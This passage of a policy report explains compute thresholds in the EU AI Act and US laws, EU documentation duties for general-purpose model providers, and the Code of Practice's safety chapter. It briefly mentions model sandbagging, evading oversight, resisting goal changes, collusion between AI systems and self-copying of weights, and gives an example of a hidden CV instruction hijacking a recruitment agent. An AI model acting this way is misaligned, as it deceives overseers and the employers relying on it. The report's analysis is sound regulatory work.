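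These are good reasons to impose duties on the whole company, but less convincing reasons to drop compute from the trigger. A spending threshold would miss a developer that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, and companies would argue about what counts as AI research just as they argue about what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed approach, in which a model brings the company under the law but the duties cover the company's wider activities. SB 53, which California enacted a few months later, comes close to this.

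A government can also restrict models without publishing a trigger. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the US advocacy group ARI, the Trump administration has regularly prevented releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Developers can tell in advance whether rules apply to them if there is even a crude numerical threshold.

### How well the thresholds have held up

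Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute. Epoch AI's test of its method for estimating compute from benchmark scores gives an idea of the effect. It applied the method to models whose compute it already knew. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its scores, above the threshold. DeepSeek-V2 had used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the Qwen result alone proves little, but it illustrates how a model below a compute threshold can perform like one above it.

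Lawmakers should lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient if they want to cover models that reach a fixed level of dangerous capability. If they want to cover the most advanced models of the day, they should raise it as the leading developers use more compute. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold.

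**Compute at run time.** In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such models do better on many tasks when given more time to reason, which uses extra compute after training. Caputo (2025) argues that compute-based rules suited a period when developers made progress by scaling up pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), and that growing evidence suggests this period is ending. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none bases an obligation on compute used at run time.

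The change has affected small models more than large ones. Epoch AI believes o1 and its successor o3 were probably above 10^25 FLOP anyway, while the mini versions were probably below it. Yet according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o3-mini matched the full o1 in mathematics and coding within months.

Reasoning models also need more training after pretraining. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave this later training out when counting a model's training compute, partly because it usually amounted to about 1% of pretraining compute. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20% of total training compute. The higher estimates make the EU's decision to include this training look better than it did in 2024.

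**Distillation.** A developer can train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". Suppose the developer in the example has its 400-billion-parameter model write 2 trillion tokens of private training data, and then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the total is:

- writing the data: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP;
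- training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The student model's training compute is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines exclude from this total the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent model, even though much of the student's ability comes from the parent. This seems to be the clearest gap in the EU's rules. The Commission could still designate the student model, but would first have to identify it.

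An agent's abilities depend partly on its tools and on how many copies run at once. But Nannini and colleagues explain that the compute threshold applies only to the underlying model. If the software firm ran five hundred copies of a small model in parallel to find and question applicants, only the compute used to train that one model would count toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a group is less dangerous than one large model simply because each member took less compute to train.

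Annex XIII provides a partial remedy, since it lets the Commission consider a model's scalability and access to tools when deciding whether to designate it. But designation would place the new duties on the model's provider. The software firm, which chose the tools and the number of copies, would have only the duties that apply to its system.

The thresholds still cover the largest models, as lawmakers intended. They are much less reliable for small models that get their abilities from larger ones or from run-time compute and tools. To cover those models, the EU relies on designation, while the US laws apply only if the developer has also trained a model above 10^26 operations.

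### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI's counts are the most detailed, but they stop in mid-2025. The 10^26 figures for 2026 and 2027 are projections from its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

| Threshold | Models above it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | At least 324 | May 2025 |
| 10^25 | 33, and 22 more that might be | Mid-2025 |
| 10^26 | About 10 (projected) | 2026 |
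| 10^26 | About 30 (projected; 10 to 80 in other scenarios) | Start of 2027 |

The training summaries that providers of general-purpose models must publish give a rough indication of how many models are covered in 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group in Dublin, counted 39 summaries in August 2026 and estimated that 20 more models should have had one. That makes about 60 models, not counting older ones whose providers have until August 2027 to comply.

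The number of models above the 10^25 threshold has almost certainly grown well beyond 33. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

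Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions adding further thresholds as well as changing the number. California has a weaker mechanism. SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment of its definitions, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

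An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This order is awkward because the criteria matter most for the small models that a compute threshold misses. The official text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

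*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, which would match the American one, and to review it periodically. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain above the threshold. The developer in the example would no longer have the extra duties unless the Commission designated its model.

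If the threshold stays at 10^25, the Act's presumption will increasingly cover models that don't meet its definition. A new model with GPT-4's abilities would be far from the most advanced in December 2026, but if it took as much compute to train as GPT-4 did, its provider would still have to notify the Commission, argue that the model is an exception, and carry out the risk duties while waiting for an answer.

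## 2025: Documents that every general-purpose model provider must keep in the EU

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has four documentation duties, whether or not the model reaches the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine a provider that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

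### The four duties

*Article 53*, as amended in 2026 and published by the European Commission, requires the provider to write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results. The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, and they must keep it confidential. *Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and size, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, training compute and energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations and any adversarial testing.

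The provider must give downstream providers separate information so that they can understand the model's capabilities and limitations and comply with their own duties. The minimum list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* is shorter and more practical, and it leaves out compute and energy. It covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, how the model works with outside hardware and software, and the type and origin of the training data.

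The third document is a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has opted out, so the policy must in particular cover how the provider detects and respects opt-outs. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), this duty applies wherever the training took place. A developer that trained its model in Texas needs a policy before it can sell the model in Europe. The AI Office's first formal requests to developers, in August 2026, covered copyright among other subjects, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

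Only the public summary of training content is open to everyone. Its main purpose is to help people enforce their rights, for example authors whose books are in the training data or people whose personal data the provider scraped. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires:

- the amount of each type of data, in broad ranges (the developer in the example, with 15 trillion tokens, would tick "more than 10 trillion");
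- the name of every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type;
- the names and behaviour of the provider's web crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken (for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer);
- whether the provider used licensed data or its own users' data, with little further detail;
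- the AI models it used to generate synthetic data.

The last item partly makes up for the gap that distillation leaves in the compute thresholds. The provider of a student model must name the parent model in the summary, or describe the parent if it is not on the market.

If the provider trains the model further on new data, it should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models released before August 2025 may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they have to explain those gaps.

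| Document | Who may read it | When it is due | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office, and national authorities through it | Ready when the model goes on the market; supplied on request | Ten years, under the Code of Practice |
| Information for downstream providers | Firms that build on the model or intend to | When the model goes on the market | Ten years, under the Code of Practice |
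| Copyright policy | AI Office, on request; publication is voluntary | In place when the model goes on the market | No fixed period |
| Training summary | Everyone | By the day the model goes on the market | No fixed period; new versions link to earlier ones |

The ten-year retention period comes from the Code, as Article 53 sets none. The period starts on the day the model goes on the market and covers earlier versions of the documentation as well as the current one.

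### The Model Documentation Form

The Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines a provider's technical documentation and its information for downstream providers in one Model Documentation Form. Boxes beside each field show whether the entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Signatories should give downstream providers their part without waiting for a request. Authorities must ask for theirs, state their legal basis and purpose, and request only what they strictly need.

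The table shows the main fields as the developer in the example might complete them.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, acceptable use policy, intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | 4.0 × 10^11 | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| Hardware, software and other means needed to integrate the model | No | No | Yes |
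| Type, origin and curation of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of training data | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | No |
| Checks for bias and for unsuitable data sources | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training method and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | 84 days | 1 to 3 months | No |
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |

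The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture entry and 400 for the training process entry, so the form should not greatly burden even a small company.

Two blanks in the last column cause problems for the software firm behind the recruitment assistant. The firm is responsible for a product that might mark down older applicants, but it doesn't automatically receive the developer's account of how it checked the training data for bias. It also doesn't automatically receive the figure for training compute, which it would need to work out whether its own fine-tuning used more than a third of that amount.

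A downstream provider can ask a signatory for additional information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, but it has to know what to ask for. The signatory must normally supply the information within 14 days, though it can still protect its trade secrets.

The form also has no field for evaluation results, even though Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include them. A provider that completes only the form may therefore fail to comply with the Act. The Code states in its objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

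### What the builder of an agent needs to know

These duties exist because a downstream provider often can't meet its own duties without facts that only the model provider has. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the maker of a high-risk system must document how the system interacts with other software and AI systems, which software versions it relies on and any requirements for updates. The software firm can test its assistant on sample CVs, but those tests won't reveal where the training data came from or whether the developer plans to replace the model next month.

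The form serves this purpose fairly well for a product in which a manager reads each answer before acting on it, but much less well for an agent. The most relevant entries for an agent are a field for the kinds of system into which the model can, or should not, be integrated, with "autonomous systems" among the examples, and a general description of the technical means of integration.

The form's biggest omission is reliability over many steps. It has no place to record how often the model gets a single tool call right, or how often an agent finishes a whole task without a mistake. Suppose the agent has to make 50 tool calls to fill the night porter's job, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, it will finish without a mistake about 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 97% per call, the figure falls to 22%. A difference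 in accuracy that hardly matters in a chatbot can therefore decide whether an agent is fit for sale.

The firm would also want to know how the model handles hostile text. For example, an applicant could use white text on a white page to hide an instruction in a CV that tells the agent to rank them first. The developer may have measured how often such attacks succeed and may know which defences help, but the form does not require it to share this. The form also has no field for changes in behaviour between versions. An update that made the model more likely to send emails without confirmation would be serious for the hotel chain, even if the developer considered it minor.

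A standard form could cover these things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of what they make public, including the protocols a model supports for working with agents, a log of changes, and the defences against attacks recommended to developers who build on it. One of the index's researchers, Rishi Bommasani, was vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's Transparency chapter, so the drafters presumably knew of such questions. Their form follows the annexes closely, and those were written before agents were common products. The Commission can amend Annexes XI and XII by delegated act, without a new statute.

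### Open-source models and providers outside the EU

Providers of open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation or supply the information for downstream providers. To qualify for this exemption, they must release the model under a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, licences limited to research or non-commercial use do not qualify.

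The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and it never covers the copyright policy or the training summary. The developer in the example would still have all four duties if it published its 400-billion-parameter model under a free licence. If it published the 30-billion-parameter student this way, it would only have to provide the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the Commission designated the student as a model with systemic risk.

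The reasoning is that anyone can examine a published model, but the weights don't show what data the developer used or which tests the model failed. Wan and colleagues found two groups of open developers: IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81 points out of 100, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which averaged 30. A firm that builds on an exempt model can run any test it likes, but it has no right under Article 53 to information from the developer.

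A provider established outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the market. Under Article 54 of the Act, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and deals with the AI Office. This gives the AI Office a contact in the EU if a developer in California or Hangzhou does not reply. Open-source models without systemic risk are also exempt from this requirement. The training summary must name the representative, so the public can see who it is. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the AI Office expects providers to have made this appointment already.

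### How much companies disclose

For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough information. Of the indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers collected public information.

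The average score was about 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed many of the indicators in 2025, so part of the fall may come from harder questions, but part of it comes from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and how people use their models, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

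Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code works, since more open companies may also have been more willing to sign. A low score doesn't show that a company breached the Act, because the index measures only public information. Most of the Model Documentation Form is meant for the AI Office and downstream providers, so nobody else can tell how well companies complete it.

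The training summaries are public, so outsiders can check them against the law's template, but for several months providers published little. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* says that OpenAI, Google and Mistral released only very brief accounts with their new models in 2025, far short of the template. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, suggests that companies were exploiting the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

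*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading the summaries. The method divides the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether a description is clear. Each check gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Averages of these scores, weighted by importance, give one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

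In January 2026, researchers found only five documents to grade, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The document for Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A file for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. It was not labelled as a summary under the Act, and its answer to whether Microsoft had used public data was that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information.

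After enforcement began, the number of summaries listed on the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page rose from 39 in August to 80 by early December 2026. Of the 64 the lab had graded, 15 earned a B or better for transparency, most of them from small companies and public projects. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta received a C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness.

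Blankvoort and colleagues grade more strictly than the law in one respect, because they count the template's optional fields as mandatory. But the specific failings AIAL reported in August concern required fields. No provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were included. Others wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether they did.

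The group also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary and have none. The count is preliminary, and some of these models may share a summary with another model. The list includes four of IBM's Granite models and two from Writer, the two companies that scored highest on the transparency index. A company can apparently disclose information voluntarily and still lack the document that EU law requires, which is a good reason to check the two separately.

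### The trade-secret objection

Developers regard their training data as one of their main advantages over competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic gave only general descriptions in their first disclosures under a similar Californian law and left out dataset details that companies consider commercially sensitive, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). A rival that knew exactly which sources a developer had chosen, and in what proportions, could avoid many expensive experiments.

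The Commission replies that the template already protects this information. A provider does not have to reveal the mix of its sources, the names of the companies that license data to it, or private datasets that are not publicly known. The more technical details go to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential. The public gets mostly a list of public datasets and websites, and website owners can often see a company's crawler in their own records anyway.

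This reply seems convincing for the summary. If companies were only protecting secrets, they would probably complete the harmless fields and omit the sensitive ones, but some have omitted even the names of their crawlers, which website owners need to block them. Fear of lawsuits may be a stronger reason to withhold information, because a list of scraped websites identifies possible claimants. The Act does not protect companies from that risk, since the summary's purpose is to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

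The objection has more force for downstream providers. The duty to inform them is subject to trade secret protection, and the developer first decides what counts as a trade secret. If the software firm asks how often hidden instructions fool the model, the developer can answer that the figure would help attackers, and it may be right. The AI Office has opened a channel for downstream providers to report such problems, but a small firm may hesitate to complain about the supplier its only product depends on.

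## 2025: EU risk duties for the most capable models

The developer in the example used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model, so the AI Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. The developer therefore has four duties beyond the documents that every provider must keep. They have applied since 2 August 2025. The text of Article 55, in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires the provider to:

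- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures;
- keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure.

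The Act defines systemic risk narrowly, as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models.

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough, how much risk is too much, or how many days count as undue delay. For companies that sign the Code of Practice, its Safety and Security chapter supplies most of these details. In July 2025, CSET described the chapter as the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text and a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The experts wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

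Suppose the developer signs the Code, notifies the Commission of its model on 1 March while still training it, and plans to release it in September.

### The safety framework

The developer first needs a safety framework, which covers the whole company. It must describe:

- the levels of risk the developer distinguishes, called risk tiers, and how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable;
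- the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders can influence its decision to release a model;
- who in the company is responsible for what;
- how it will update the framework.

The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, here by 29 March, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives companies a template. It is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the chapter.

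After release, the developer must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if something undermines it, such as a serious incident with a similar model. The review must assess whether the developer followed the framework and explain any lapses. Each new version needs a changelog explaining what changed and why.

The developer must also run quick tests during training. It chooses when to run them, for example each time it has used another fifth of the planned compute, but must justify the timing in the framework. A worrying result should lead to a fuller assessment.

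### Identifying and testing the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks:

1. **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack much worse.
2. **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
3. **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
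4. **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The developer must then look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power, but the developer decides which of them its model poses. For example, if the model marks down older applicants, the developer could leave that risk out after concluding that it is not specific to advanced capabilities, because much weaker models can be biased in the same way.

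For each risk on its list, the developer writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks. It gathers information from research and past incidents, tests the model, works out how the harm might occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a single word, such as "moderate".

The rules on testing are stricter. Underestimating a model is dangerous, so evaluators must get the best performance they can from it. If the gang in the scenario could fine-tune the model or give it hacking tools, the evaluators must do at least as well. They also have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Part of the testing must be open-ended,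 because a fixed list of questions would miss capabilities that nobody expected.

**Outside evaluators.** The developer must also have external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must be financially and managerially independent of the developer, with expertise in the risk and adequate security of their own. The developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also do so if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

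Experts supported outside testing before the Code existed. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce that risk, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. The Code's version is weaker than a fully independent audit because the developer chooses the evaluator, though the developer must explain its choice to the AI Office. The AI Office has also published the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

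The exception for similar models matters for small updates and smaller versions of a model. The developer can use it if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a "safe reference model", raises no materially different scenario and has no known difference that would increase the risk. The reference model must normally have passed the full assessment. A model released before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can also serve, even if it never went through that assessment, provided the developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

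### How the chapter covers agents

The chapter applies to models, not systems, so it places no duties on the software firm behind the recruitment agent. But the model's developer must consider what it can reasonably foresee about the software others will build around the model and the computing power available at run time.

Many sources of risk on the chapter's list are characteristic of agents. They include a model's ability to operate autonomously, plan over long periods, use tools and evade human oversight, and any tendency to resist changes to its goals or collude with other AI systems. The list also covers circumstances outside the model, such as its access to tools, the degree of human oversight and how easily many copies can be run at once. The compute threshold does not depend on these circumstances, but the developer of a model above it has to take them into account.

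Tests must match the model's expected use, including equivalent tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a task in steps). The developer has to consider any integrations planned for the model, and any it knows its customers already use with similar models. If it knows that firms connect its current model to email and calendars, testing the new one in a bare chat window would not be enough. A developer that knows little about its customers has less to do here, although other parts of the chapter require it to monitor how people use the model.

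A model may also need a new assessment if it gains access to new tools after release or uses much more run-time compute, even if the developer has not changed its weights. Safeguards include ways to identify agents, special protocols for communication between them, and tools for monitoring incidents.

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse, while the Act itself has relatively little on the misuse of agents. But most agent failures are not systemic. If a recruitment agent books two candidates for the same interview or emails a rejection to the wrong person, the Code's safety and security chapter is unlikely to help, because its measures are for harm on a much larger scale.

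### Risk tiers and the decision to release

For each of the four specified risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. The model must not yet have reached at least one of these tiers, so that the developer has decided in advance what would count as more dangerous. When applying the tiers, the developer must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

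Suppose the developer uses 50 network break-in tasks to define its tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the "serious" tier if it completes 25 of them and the "critical" tier if it completes 45. Earlier tests underestimated its models by up to five tasks, so the developer treats a score of 20 as reaching the serious tier. At first, the new model completes 17 tasks. Given professional hacking tools and more time to reason, it completes 22. The developer therefore places it in the serious tier, which it would have missed without the extra tools and time or without the five-task margin.

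Reaching a tier does not by itself prevent release. In this case, the developer's framework prescribes two safeguards for that tier, a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks and a rule that only vetted security companies can use the unfiltered version. The developer adds both, tests whether attackers can get past them, and assesses the risk again. The safeguards do not change the model's score, but they may make the remaining risk acceptable.

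If the developer concludes that the risk is acceptable, it can go ahead. If not, it must restrict or withhold the model, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. The same rule covers further development and use inside the company, so the developer may have to stop training as well as cancel the launch.

### Safeguards and security

Safeguards must withstand people who are trying to defeat them. The developer can filter training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users type and what the model produces, release the model in stages, or use other appropriate methods. It must also consider how it will distribute the model, because a filter on an online service would do little for a model whose weights anyone can download.

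To prevent theft, the developer sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it must be able to keep out. These include a non-state group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The group already has substantial hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders, which under the chapter include an AI model that tries to copy its own weights.

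The minimum does not expressly include foreign intelligence services, but the goal must cover "other expected threat actors". A developer whose model would interest such a service would therefore struggle to justify leaving it out.

The chapter's measures for meeting the goal include keeping a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, checking the backgrounds of staff who can reach them, and testing the model in isolated environments. The developer must take each measure or use an alternative that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

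### The model report and monitoring after release

The safety framework covers the company's general approach, whereas the model report covers one model. The AI Office must have access to the report by the day of release, but the developer does not need its approval. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer supplies an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The main contents are:

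| Part of the report | What the developer in the example would include |
|---|---|
| Description of the model | Capabilities, training method, expected uses, the principles it should follow and the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message) |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why 22 completed tasks and the two safeguards make the cyber risk acceptable, and what would change that conclusion |
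| Evaluations | All relevant results, the methods, and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| Safeguards and security | How each safeguard works, its limitations, and how security meets the goal |
| Outside reports | The external evaluators' findings, as far as confidentiality allows, or the reason there were none |
| Next steps | How the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of AI to do so |

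The random examples are a useful check, because a company could otherwise choose the ones that support its conclusion. The AI Office can also ask for more.

The developer must update the report if something materially undermines its reasons for going ahead. If a planned change to the model would do this, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it normally also has to send an update every six months. The developer has to publish a summary of the framework and the report only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

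Monitoring after release can include user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. The developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, to its written reasoning if available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It can't take legal action against evaluators for their tests or findings if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. It also can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Without these protections, a company's terms of use might allow it to block researchers whose results it dislikes.

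### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code turns Article 55's "without undue delay" into a set of deadlines, which run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
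| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even indirectly. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the response so far. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days after that. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to do it.

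Discrimination by the recruitment assistant could come under the last row of the table, even if the developer had decided bias was not a systemic risk. The developer would probably first hear of it from the software firm, a newspaper or a court case. Because the reporting deadline depends on when the developer becomes aware of an incident, a developer that monitors its model poorly may be able to report later. The chapter partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media and police reports, and to tell downstream providers and users how to report them.

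In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

### Who is responsible inside the company

A developer under pressure to release a model might let the executive in charge of the launch also decide whether it is safe. Measure 8.1 of the Code requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities across the company. It also describes an arrangement that normally counts as compliance:

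| Responsibility | Task | Who has it in the Code's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management and check on it | A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
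| Assurance | Tell the board whether risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The people who create the risk must manage it, and others check their work. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement, such as one board member instead of a committee.

The measure is open to interpretation because it uses words such as "suitable" and "appropriate". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, focuses on this measure because it most needs clarification. The study interprets the measure according to its ordinary wording, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. It also applies the general principles of EU law of proportionality and *effet utile* (a rule should have practical effect). It compares the measure with best practice in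 other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

Under this approach, a company would find it hard to defend a purely formal arrangement, such as a chief risk officer without staff or access to test results. Measure 8.2 supports this reading, because it requires the company to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

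### Who signed the Code

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small, and the Safety and Security chapter matters only to companies with systemic-risk models. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to ensure they apply the Code consistently.

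xAI signed only this chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign at all. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. There is no deadline, so any of them could still do so.

Article 55 requires a company that does not sign the Code to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The company could submit its own safety framework and explain how each part satisfies the Act. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that do not sign lose the legal certainty signatories have. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives. A non-signatory can design a different procedure, but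 should expect questions if it omits something the Code includes, such as outside evaluation.

Signatories also have to show that they follow the Code. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its practices match the Code. The article appeared on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

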